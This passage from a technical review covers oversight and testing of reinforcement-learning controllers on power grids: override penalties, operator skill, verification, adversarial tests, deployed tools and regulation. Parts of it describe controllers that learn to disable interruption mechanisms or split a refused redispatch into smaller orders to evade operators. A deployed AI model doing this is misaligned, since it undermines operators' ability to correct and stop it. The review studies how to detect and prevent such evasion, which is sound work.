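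Designers can reduce this incentive by simulating a rejected action on a copy of the grid and penalising its effects there, so that the penalty is the same whether or not anybody noticed the action. They can also review some actions at random and apply thresholds to the total change over an hour. *Parenting* (2019) tested another approach, in which an agent learned from a person's preferences between clips of its behaviour. After 50 such queries, the agent never chose to disable its interruption mechanism in 100 trials. But the test used a small maze, and the method depends on the person recognising avoidance, which would be much harder if a grid controller split one redispatch into two.

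### What if the operator is wrong?

Most of the proposals that operators reject may be safe, even if operators are usually right. Suppose 1% of proposals are dangerous, and operators reject 95% of those and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, they correctly reject 95 and wrongly reject 495. If training penalizes the controller for each rejection, 84% of the penalties fall on safe actions.

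Li and colleagues observe that people often intervene a moment late, when the controller may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty can fall on the correction. They therefore prefer to base the penalty on how far the controller's action differs from the person's, rather than use a fixed penalty. They also warn that frequent requests tire people and lead to wrong or late feedback.

A training method can tolerate poor corrections if it does not imitate them. *RLIF* (2023) takes its reward only from the expert's decision to intervene, so the expert has to recognise trouble but need not know the best remedy. However, it would still learn from the 495 wrong rejections. On a grid, designers could simulate the controller's action and the operator's after each override, and ask the operator for a reason when the controller's action does better in simulation. The operator may be wrong,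 or may know something the simulator leaves out, such as voltage limits.

### What if operators lose the skill to intervene?

If training succeeds, operators will rarely need to intervene. A controller that needs an override once in 10,000 five-minute steps needs one about every 35 days. If five teams share the shifts, each would handle a real override about twice a year. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) lists over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks to plan for. Penalizing overrides in training makes these risks worse because the penalty is meant to make overrides rarer.

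Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators test their own plans against the controller's, and having the system prompt them to check whether its proposal fits what they know. TSOs could also schedule hours in which operators run the grid themselves, to give them practice and produce new training demonstrations. The controller would have to leave the grid in a manageable state before each handover. Nobody appears to have tested on a grid whether this preserves operators' skill.

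## How can a controller be checked before it acts on a real network?

Researchers have tested almost all of the controllers described so far only in simulation. Before one of them switches real lines, a TSO would want several kinds of evidence, because each check misses failures that another can catch. The table lists the checks roughly in the order in which a TSO could run them:

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
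|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | Average performance on simulated days not used in training | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Replay of past grid days | Performance with real demand, weather and outages | Situations that have never happened |
| Search for rare failures | How often known dangers cause a blackout, and some new weak points | That no other weak points exist |
| Altered measurements | What the controller does when its data are wrong | Whether real errors look like the simulated ones |
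| Formal verification | That a property holds for every input in a set | Usually, what happens over many steps |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Delays, lost commands, the response of real protection devices | The behaviour of the whole grid |
| Shadow operation | What the controller would propose on live data | The effects of proposals that nobody carries out |

Held-out scenarios are most useful for comparing designs, and Marchesini and colleagues standardised the tasks and rewards in RL2Grid for this purpose. Such tests can also help explain why a controller performs worse. In an earlier comparison, PPO's completion fell from 78.6% of months to 35.4% when line attacks were added and the training settings changed, so either could have caused the drop. When van der Sar and colleagues used the new settings without attacks, PPO completed 70.8% of months, so the attacks account for most of the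 drop.

Before replaying past days to test a controller, designers have to restore the original generation plan, because the records include the operators' own fixes. For example, if operators shifted 60 MW between generators at 17:30 to relieve an overloaded line, the recorded generator outputs already contain that shift, so the controller never faces the overload in the replay.

### How many clean tests does a rare failure need?

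The 3/*n* rule used earlier for blackout risk follows from a short calculation. If a controller fails on a share *p* of days, and the test days are independent, the chance of *n* days without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a controller fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, or about once in 27 years, takes about 30,000 test days without a failure. If the controller fails once during the test, the test needs about 47,000 days in total.

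| Source of test days | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Simulated grid of 118 substations, power flows only | 2 hours on the laptop |
| The same, with a controller that needs 53 milliseconds per step | 5 days |
| Ten years of records | Not enough: 3,650 clean days only show a rate below 1 in 1,200 |
| Live operation | 82 years |

Only simulation can supply this many days, so the resulting bound applies to the failure rate in the simulator. Days that reuse the same 50 weather patterns are not independent, so 30,000 of them support a much weaker bound than the formula gives.

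Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more tests than bounding it. In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) simulated cascades on a 300-bus grid in ten batches of 2,000. The estimated probabilities varied widely between batches, and few cascades cut off more than 800 MW. Long cascades are rare because they need many unlikely steps in a row, and the small probabilities of those steps multiply.

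### What importance sampling saves and assumes

Importance sampling is the method, mentioned earlier, of simulating rare dangers more often and giving each one less weight. If a scenario *z* has true probability *f*(*z*) and the test draws it with probability *g*(*z*), each failure counts with the weight *w* = *f*/*g*:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(z_i)\,F_i$$

where *F_i* is 1 if scenario *i* ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose severe storms come on one day in 1,000, and the controller fails on a tenth of those days and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If half of the test days have storms, each storm failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002.

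From Guo and colleagues' variance formula, the number of tests needed to estimate *p* with a relative standard error ε is

$$n = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{w_0}{p} - 1\right)$$

where *w*₀ is the average weight of the failures and equals 1 for plain sampling. For a standard error of 10%, plain sampling needs about a million days and importance sampling about 1,900. If *w*₀ is above 1, importance sampling is worse than plain sampling.

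The saving depends on the designers knowing how common storms are and which conditions cause failures. If storms come on one day in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. The estimate would also be wrong if the controller failed on one calm day in 5,000. Its true failure rate would then be three times the estimate, but because only 950 of the 1,900 test days are calm, there is an 83% chance that it would not fail on any of them. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) makes the more general point that plain sampling is the most efficient protection against missed scenarios when nobody knows in advance which conditions are insecure. A sensible test plan would therefore include both plain sampling and sampling weighted toward storms.

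Some methods locate the dangerous scenarios automatically. Cross-entropy sampling starts with an ordinary random batch, finds the scenarios that came closest to failure, and draws the next batch near them. Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, it might find the tenth of scenarios with the highest line loading, generate variations of them, and keep the worst tenth again. Four such rounds reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, found rare instabilities on a nine-bus grid this way with less computation than plain sampling. Both methods can miss a failure that has no near misses to guide the search, such as a software fault at a particular time of day.

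### Attacking the grid and the measurements

A learned opponent searches for a controller's weak points without estimating their probability. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an RL program to disconnect lines and rewarded it for lowering the controller's reward. It could attack once every 50 steps, but not on lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout. Baidu's winning controller from 2020 survived all 864 steps of each test when there were no attacks. It survived an average of 104 steps under random attacks and 7 under learned ones.

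They then gave KAIST's winning controller further training against different opponents. The table shows the average number of steps it survived on the 36-substation grid, out of 864:

| Opponent in training | No attacks in test | Random attacks | Attacks favouring loaded lines | Learned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Favours loaded lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
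| Learned | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against the learned opponent improved the controller's results in every test, including the one without attacks. Training against random attacks made the controller do worse against learned ones, so passing a random-attack test is weak evidence that a controller can withstand a determined attacker. Even with the best version, the network blacked out after about 28 hours of learned attacks. Each test used only ten scenarios.

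Pan and colleagues' opponent changes the grid itself. A different test leaves the grid alone and changes what the controller observes, as a broken sensor or an intruder might. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* describes three programs that do this to a controller on a 14-substation grid:

- One makes random errors. It sets a measurement to zero or multiplies it by noise, for half an hour on average.
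- One shifts measurements by up to 10%, in whichever direction makes the controller's best action look least attractive.
- One uses RL to learn when to interfere and which values to change.

With a 20% chance of a new random error at each step, the controller survived about 95% as long as with correct data. The 10% shifts also did little damage. The learned interference cut survival to below 30% of normal, although it changed only about 53 decisions per 1,000 steps. The timing of bad data evidently matters more than the amount. But the learned program could also replace a measurement with zero or a huge number, which a simple plausibility check would catch. A fairer test would screen the controller's data with the same check that a control room uses.

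### Proving what a neural network will do

Formal verification checks whether a controller satisfies a given property for every input in a defined set, whereas tests check only a sample of inputs. It requires a way to bound the controller's output over the whole set.

Take the earlier grid of two parallel lines, which can carry a transfer of at most 75 MW before the first line overloads. Suppose a one-neuron network reads the transfer *x* and orders a reduction of

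$$y = \max(0,\ x - 72)$$

The input set is every transfer *x* from 60 to 90 MW, and the property to prove is that the remaining transfer, *x* − *y*, never exceeds 75 MW. A crude method bounds *x* and *y* separately. Since *x* is at most 90 MW and *y* is at least 0, this method shows only that the remainder is at most 90 MW, which is too loose to prove the property.

A better method replaces the neuron's bend with a straight line. For any α between 0 and 1, *y* ≥ α(*x* − 72), so

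$$x - y \ \le\ (1-\alpha)\,x + 72\,\alpha$$

The bound is 90 MW again with α = 0, 81 MW with α = 0.5, and 72 MW with α = 1, which proves the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN works the same way but tunes thousands of such slopes at once. If the best slopes still don't prove the property, it splits the problem into cases, here *x* below 72 and *x* above 72, and bounds each one separately.

The input set can include measurement errors. If the sensor may read up to *e* MW too low, the same reasoning shows that the remaining transfer is at most 72 + *e* MW, so the property still holds for errors of up to 3 MW.

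Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced formal verification to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They used neural networks to classify grid states as safe or unsafe under N-1 rules. To verify a network, they gave every neuron an on/off variable and had an optimiser find the smallest change to an input that would change its classification. For a network with four layers of 100 neurons on a 162-bus grid, the optimiser found no answer within 50 minutes. After they removed 80% of the network's connections and retrained it, the optimiser found the answer in 22 seconds.

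Proving how a neural network classifies grid states does not prove that its classifications are correct. For a nine-bus grid, researchers proved that one neural network classifies every state within 32.7% of minimum load and generation as safe. The truly safe region extended to only 31.7%, so the neural network provably classifies some unsafe states near the edge as safe.

The largest example here is by Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. Their networks have three layers and predict the voltages that go with the cheapest dispatch. The input set lets every load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They used α,β-CROWN to bound the worst violation of each limit, and for some networks they also penalised a quick version of these bounds during training. The table shows how far voltages could exceed their limits, as a percentage of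 nominal voltage:

| Grid | Neurons per layer | Worst of 5,000 tests, trained with bounds | Proved bound, trained with bounds | Proved bound, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 100 | 0% | 13% | 344% |
| 118 buses | 100 | 2% | 38% | 132% |
| 300 buses | 150 | 8% | 37% | 273% |
| 793 buses | 250 | 5% | 35% | 5,300% |

A bound of 35% means that the verifier could not rule out an error that large within its time limit, though the network may never make one. The bound is still too loose for a grid whose voltages must stay within about 10% of nominal. The best result was on the 57-bus grid, where training with bounds produced a proof that no line exceeds its limit. The proof covers only the flows implied by the predicted voltages. On the largest grid, the predicted voltages matched the actual demand at individual buses only to about 85%.

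The edges of the input set need particular attention. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, found that proved worst cases lay at the boundary of the training range and could be ten times as large as those found by ordinary testing. Training on a wider range than the network will meet in use made these worst cases smaller.

None of these networks chooses switching actions. For a topology controller, a suitable rule might be that it never prefers opening line 8 when line 7 is above 95%, for any measurements within 5% of a given state. Existing tools can check such a rule for a single decision. But *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy can pass at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Proofs over many steps need a model of the grid as well as the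 neural network, and the number of possible states grows too fast for large problems. For now, a TSO could verify a few absolute prohibitions but would have to rely on simulation for everything that unfolds over hours.

### Where the simulator and the network differ

All the checks so far depend on a model or on old records. Su and colleagues warn that a controller may satisfy its constraints in theory and break them in service because the model was inaccurate. For a topology controller, the main differences are these:

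| Part of the grid | Typical simulator | Real network | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Same overload rule for every line | Each relay has its own settings, some of them wrong | Vary the settings at random |
| Voltage and dynamics | Grid settles at once after each action | Voltages and generators swing for seconds | Run chosen actions in a dynamic simulator |
| Measurements | Exact and current | Noisy, late or missing | Add errors recorded in the control room |
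| Equipment | Fixed limits, switches always work | Limits change with the weather, breakers jam | Lower the limits, block some commands |
| Operators | Absent | They react to the controller | Put people in the simulation |

A small change in equipment can matter. If hot weather lowers a line's limit by 10%, a loading that the controller calculates as 0.95 is really 1.06.

A controller that works well alone can cause problems when operators act at the same time, and testing it alone would not reveal them. Suppose a line is 10 MW over its limit, and the operator and the controller each order a shift that relieves it by 10 MW. The line ends up 10 MW below its limit. If both then cancel their shifts because the problem seems to be solved, the overload returns.

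Testing a controller on another grid is a weaker check than it may seem if both grids run in the same simulator, as they did in the transfer test of Malik's shielded controller. Testing it in a second simulator with different assumptions is more informative.

No list of tests will cover every difference, so a TSO also needs to define the conditions in which the test results apply. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls these conditions the "operational design domain". The system must detect when it has left the domain and switch to a safe fallback. For a grid controller, the domain might require at most two lines out of service, demand within the tested range and all measurements less than a minute old.

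### From the simulator to the control room

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the controller to real relays and control-room software, while a fast simulator models the grid. This can expose timing and communication failures. Splitting a busbar requires operating several switches in the right order, but Grid2Op treats the split as one action that always succeeds. In a hardware test, engineers can block a command partway through the sequence and check whether the controller detects that the substation is only partly reconfigured.

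The next step is shadow operation, in which the controller receives live data and logs its proposals while operators run the grid as usual. When the controller and the operators disagree, engineers can simulate both choices. The log also shows how often the controller would have acted and how it handles missing data.

The weakness of shadow operation is that the controller's actions are never carried out, so it never has to handle their results. If it proposes splitting a substation at noon and nobody does, the substation is still unsplit at five o'clock. A mistake that takes five hours to cause an overload won't appear in the log unless engineers simulate the rest of the day. A year of shadow operation also covers only 365 days, so even after a perfect record, the true failure rate could still be 0.8% per day.

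Engineers can hide the proposals from operators at first to keep the comparison fair, then show them later to test whether operators notice bad advice. Inserting a few proposals known to be harmful could measure this, as long as a second check prevents anyone from carrying them out.

### Tests for reversibility and handover

Standard scores do not measure whether operators can undo what a controller did or take over from it. The four tests below are proposals. The first two adapt published measures, and the other two appear to have no precedent on a power grid:

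| Test | Procedure | Result to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo on demand | Pick actions at random and order their reversal after five minutes, one hour and six hours | Share reversed within 15 minutes without an overload | Adapted from a measure of return to the undisturbed state |
| Return to security | After each action or line loss, run the full N-1 check at every step | Median time, slowest 5%, share that never return | Adapted from a measure of recovery time |
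| Refused action | Reject a proposal and let the controller continue | Repeated proposals, attempts to split the action, extra blackouts | New, though similar to off-switch tests in small mazes |
| Worst-moment handover | Stop the controller when the grid has least time left | Minutes until the first line trips, success of the operators who take over | New |

The published measures come from *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, which compares a grid run on altered data with an undisturbed copy. In one example, the two matched again after about 20 steps, and in another, after about 200, or 17 hours. The comparison puts each grid's measurements and switch positions into one list of numbers and calculates the angle between the two lists. Large power flows dominate the result, so two grids can score as almost 100% similar even when only one has a split substation. An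 undo test should therefore compare switch positions separately.

In the second test, an average recovery time can hide failures. If 95 out of 100 actions lead back to N-1 security in ten minutes and five never do, the average over the successful cases is still ten minutes. The test is practical to run because checking every step of the six hours after an action takes about 11 seconds on the 118-substation grid.

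In the refusal test, a controller that observes only the present state of the grid will probably repeat a refused proposal every five minutes, because it has no record of the refusal. Adding recent refusals to its observations would fix this. Testers should also add up redispatch over the hour after a refusal, to catch a controller that splits the refused order into smaller ones.

The handover test should stop the controller at the worst moment of the day, because a random stop can easily miss it. If a controller makes one risky sequence of four switching actions a day, a random stop falls within it only 1.4% of the time. A program can find the worst moment by copying the simulated grid at each of the day's 288 steps, stopping the controller in the copy and simulating the next two hours. The whole search takes about six seconds on the laptop.

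Real operators would then take over at those moments in a training simulator, with only the warning that the controller would give in service. The sessions would also show what information the operators looked for first and could not find on their screens. But such sessions are slow, and 30 successful handovers would not rule out a failure rate of up to 10%.

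## What runs in control rooms today, and what do the rules require?

Grid operators already use software that recommends switching plans, and some let software adjust generation or voltage without prior human approval. But no transmission system operator appears to let a policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) switch lines or split substations on its own. Su and colleagues note that RL is rarely used in the real world, and mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy systems.

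| System | Where | What it does | Method | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | TenneT, Netherlands | Recommends substation layouts for the next day | Optimisation | Operators |
| ToOp | In testing at 50Hertz and Elia | Proposes substation layouts | Optimisation | Operators |
| Optimizer Autopilot | Swissgrid, Switzerland | Orders balancing energy | Forecasting and automatic selection | Software |
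| Automatic voltage control | France, Italy, China | Adjusts voltages | Conventional control and optimisation | Software |
| Voltage-control prototype | Jiangsu, China | Chooses voltage settings for generators | RL | Unclear |

### How GridOptions makes its recommendations

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call its GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in a TSO's control room, although it contains no trained policy. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flows. Operators study the next day's forecasts every evening and can wait about an hour for advice. The full method has five steps:

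1. Calculate the flows for every layout and hour with the DC approximation, including the flows after each possible loss. Leave out layouts with more than three open busbar couplers (the switches that join the busbars of a substation) or with fewer than two lines or transformers on a busbar.
2. Keep the layouts that stay within limits for the longest time.
3. Find the sequence of layouts with the lowest total cost, and repeat this with many different weights.
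4. Group similar plans and pick 20 to 30 that differ from each other.
5. Check these with the full power-flow equations, in the same software that operators use.

Step 3 solves

$$\min_{g_1,\dots,g_T} \ \sum_{t} \sum_{i} w_i\, c_i(g_{t-1}, g_t)$$

where *g_t* is the layout in hour *t*, each *c_i* is one kind of cost and *w_i* is its weight. The costs include line loading with and without a loss, the number of switching times, the number of open couplers, and how much each change alters the layout. A high weight on switching produces a plan that keeps one layout all day, while a high weight on loading produces a more active plan with wider margins.

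Operators then compare the plans in a table that gives the highest loading, the substations to change and the number of open couplers for each hour. The default plan keeps every coupler closed all day. Leyli-abadi and colleagues see an advantage in presenting evidence for and against several options, because operators may accept or reject a single recommendation without much thought.

Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. On one day, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion. Viebahn and colleagues do not report how often operators carried out a plan.

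Producing a new set of plans every day was impractical because the calculations were slow and operators have to understand an unfamiliar layout thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT therefore deployed a fixed shortlist, which the tool tests against each day's forecast. The developers revise the list about once a month after going through new plans with the operators. This gives up some possible relief, but operators only see layouts they have had time to study. The L2RPN scores did not reward this familiarity.

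### A day on which the normal layout was never secure

TenneT's researchers have since measured what it costs to stay close to the normal layout. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, score each day's plan on four things: the highest loading after any single loss, the largest number of extra busbars in use, and

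$$w = \sum_{t=1}^{23} \mathbf{1}[\,g_t \ne g_{t-1}\,], \qquad z = \sum_{t=0}^{23} \mathbf{1}[\,g_t \ne g_{\text{ref}}\,]$$

Here *w* is the number of layout changes during the day, *z* is the number of hours spent outside the reference topology, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The algorithm finds every plan that cannot be improved on one score without worsening another.

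A planning algorithm was tested on real data from one very congested day on part of the Dutch grid. It found about 164 million plans, but these had only 83 different combinations of scores. The algorithm took less than three minutes once the flows for each layout were available. In half an hour of computing, an evolutionary search found no plan that avoided N-1 overloads, although some plans avoided them with only one change of layout during the day.

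In the reference topology, the highest loading after a single loss ranged from 100% to 144% over the day. Every plan that kept this loading below 100% never used the reference topology during the 24 hours. The most secure plans reduced it to about 80%, using up to three extra busbars and five layout changes.

Two of the training methods described earlier, a distance penalty and a reversion rule that checks only the present line loading, would have pushed a controller towards a layout that was not N-1 secure. Undoing a switching action can also be mechanically easy but leave the grid insecure. Operators could have rejoined the busbars with a few commands, but at seven in the evening the loss of one component would then have loaded a line to 142%.

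The study covers a single day and treats the forecasts as exact. It uses the DC approximation, so it does not check voltages. Groeneveld and colleagues propose the algorithm for day-ahead planning and do not report that operators use it.

### What operators do with advice

Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, watched eight operators in a TenneT control room during two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. The GridOptions tool was still at an early stage, and operators compared its options with their own judgement. They cross-checked most of their tools this way because they bear the responsibility for the decision. They also had reason to check the forecasts, which ran only every one to three hours, often differed from what was happening on the grid, and did not explain why a problem would occur.

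In one incident, a branch's loading rose to 110% although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The operator waited and prepared a backup plan. When the loading reached 120%, the operator simulated two switching options and rejected both because neither gave enough relief. Koster also describes a senior operator who handled an unexpected overload by isolating a "pocket" of the grid. This worked quickly but left the grid less able to withstand a further failure.

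Operators sometimes temporarily accept an N-1 loading of 100% to 120%, according to Koster. A controller that treated N-1 security as an absolute limit would be stricter than the people it assists. A controller trained to imitate operators would learn the exceptions, but the recorded switching actions would not include the reasons for them, such as a forecast that the wind was about to drop.

Swissgrid's operators were more sceptical. The company's tool for ordering balancing energy began as decision support, and Steiner recounts in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that operators asked why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done for decades. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took too much time, and Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use. The company then decided to make the tool fully automatic.

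These accounts cover only two control rooms, and the Swiss one comes from the company's own communications department. Still, they suggest that advice has to fit into the time operators have. TenneT's operators choose a plan the evening before, while balancing decisions come up throughout a busy shift.

### Software that acts without asking

The Optimizer Autopilot went into operation between January and May 2025. It forecasts the gap between generation and consumption, decides how much balancing energy Switzerland needs, and orders it from the cheapest offers. Operators watch the overall situation and regularly check the results.

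According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* page, Swissgrid first uses reserves that it has to order individually and saves the reserves that respond automatically for critical situations. If the software orders too little, the faster automatic reserves can still cover the difference. The software can also correct a poor order with another one soon afterwards, so balancing is probably a safer place to start automating than switching.

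In *Swissgrid is ready for the energy future*, Swissgrid's chairman, Bult, and chief executive, Zumwald, put the savings at tens of millions of francs. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, but it credits better procurement processes as well as the Autopilot, so the drop does not show the software's effect alone. None of these accounts gives figures for mistaken orders or overrides.

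RTE's automatic zone controllers also act on their own, each within a limited area. Some grids switch lines automatically too. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* notes that protection schemes already use switching as a corrective measure. Engineers decide in advance which event triggers which action, so operators know exactly what the software will do.

### Learned controllers in Chinese control centres

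The most advanced use of RL in a transmission control room seems to be for voltage control in China. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the approach as Grid Mind. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype that the team installed in the control centre of the Jiangsu Electric Power Company in November 2019. The prototype covered the city of Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, about 100 lines and 12 generators. Every five minutes, it took a snapshot of the grid and used soft actor-critic to choose voltage settings for the generators. The team updated the model twice a week.

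Over six weeks the prototype processed 7,249 snapshots and found valid settings for 99.41% of them. It cut transmission losses by an average of 3.6%. Of the 1,019 snapshots with voltages outside the permitted range, it fixed 1,014 completely and improved the other five.

These results are less conclusive than they look:

- The remaining 0.59% is about 43 snapshots, or nearly two for each day's worth of data.
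- The team made extra copies of the data before splitting them at random into training and test sets, so most test snapshots probably also appeared in training.
- Each snapshot was a separate problem, so the tests could not show whether one action made the next hour harder.
- The reward had no term for the size of a change, so the controller had no reason to prefer small ones.

The figures also come from power-flow calculations on the snapshots. In 2020, Diao and colleagues wrote that a pilot of closed-loop control, in which commands go straight to the equipment, was under way in one small zone.

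A later study from a provincial control centre in East China, *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), describes a design with several features that are more conservative. Its line-flow controller aims to keep five important corridors below 90% of their limits, and its reward penalises the total amount of control. On snapshots from the first seven months of 2020, it kept all five below 90% while changing generation by at most 5%. The design also checks each proposal with a full power-flow calculation before anyone implements it.

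The controller worked on top of the centre's existing automatic voltage and generation control, which would remain if the controller were switched off. But the study again scores separate snapshots, and it does not make clear whether the controller's commands reached the power plants.

### Why switching is still left to people

The *Network Topology Optimisation* project at NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, reviewed the tools available worldwide. NESO expects such tools to become an essential part of daily operations, but it found none that handles line loading, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. Trials were confined to test environments or limited support in control rooms. Calculations with the full power-flow equations were still too slow for decisions during the day, and the user interfaces were too basic for control-room use.

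*TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (DataCentreNews UK, April 2026) reports that TenneT's new software runs standard security studies at least ten times as fast as before. At that rate, a check that used to take five minutes would take at most 30 seconds, which leaves time to test a proposed switching action before carrying it out.

TenneT and RTE are also partners in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project on power grids, railways and air traffic. In the project's framework, set out by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the software anticipates problems, proposes actions and learns from operators' feedback, while people keep a role in the decision. The framework builds partly on RTE's design for an assistant that raises an alarm when its confidence is low, an idea that shaped the 2021 L2RPN contest.

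Other recent projects are further removed from controlling equipment. VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) describes Fraunhofer's GridCompanion, which runs in a laboratory and simplifies analysis without interfering with operations. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a model at a large Chinese complex of hydropower, wind and solar plants cut the time for forecasting and planning river inflows from one or two hours to about ten minutes. Forecasts like these affect what operators do, but a person or another program still has to choose the action.

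### The EU AI Act

The main rules for grids and AI require human oversight, a fallback and N-1 security. None requires reversible action as such, though a few provisions come close.

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Act's duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amendment's other date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety laws, not to a controller in a TSO's control room.

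It can be hard to decide whether a controller is a safety component. The Act's preamble describes such components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A shield that blocks dangerous switching would probably count, while a program that searches for cheaper redispatch might not. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some conventional optimisation software from the definition of AI, so GridOptions could be exempt from duties that would apply to a neural network making the same recommendations.

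For high-risk systems, three duties matter most here:

- **Oversight.** The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.
- **Robustness.** The system must cope with errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If it keeps learning in service, its developers must deal with the risk that its own biased outputs feed back into its training.
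- **Records.** The system must log events automatically, and the company using it must normally keep the logs for at least six months.

The word "reverse" applies to the system's output. Cancelling an order to open a line does not close the line, and after a few hours operators may be unable to close it. The duty to allow a safe stop is more demanding if it covers the grid as well as the software. Designers would need something like the takeover cost or the handover test described earlier to meet it.

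### Operating rules in Europe and North America

The EU's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation applies to transmission system operators (TSOs) whatever software they use. It requires them to simulate each contingency on their list and prepare remedies for those that would break a limit. They do not have to meet the N-1 criterion during a switching sequence, or while preparing and activating a remedy. A controller that enforced the criterion at every five-minute step would again be stricter than the rule.

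The guideline also sets criteria for choosing between remedies. TSOs should prefer effective and economical ones, and activate them as close to real time as the urgency and the activation time allow. They must consider the risk that a remedy fails, including the risk that a topology change causes a fault. Together these criteria resemble the earlier calculation of the value of waiting, but they do not include whether operators could undo the remedy afterwards.

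In North America, NERC sets and enforces reliability standards that put more weight on deadlines and staffing. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least once every 30 minutes and act when it exceeds its operating limits. For the limits that protect against cascading outages, they have at most 30 minutes to correct a violation. Certified operators must staff the control room. The half-hour interval suits people better than software, since a controller acting every five minutes could make six changes between two required assessments. A transmission operator using such a controller would need to check the grid after every action.

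NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but its white papers are advisory and not enforceable.

### Guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles are voluntary. They advise companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to design systems so that an AI component can fail without disrupting critical operations. They warn against letting large language models make safety decisions and against the loss of manual skills. They also recommend sending data from the control system to the AI rather than giving the AI permanent access to that system.

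That last recommendation is easy to follow with an advisory tool such as GridOptions. But a controller that switches lines itself needs a path back into the control system, which an intruder could also use.

A controller could follow all of these rules and still leave operators unable to undo its actions securely. On TenneT's congested day, it could have split several substations overnight, kept the grid N-1 secure, logged every action and stopped as soon as an operator told it to. The operator would then have taken over a grid that could not return to its normal layout at any hour of the day without losing N-1 security.
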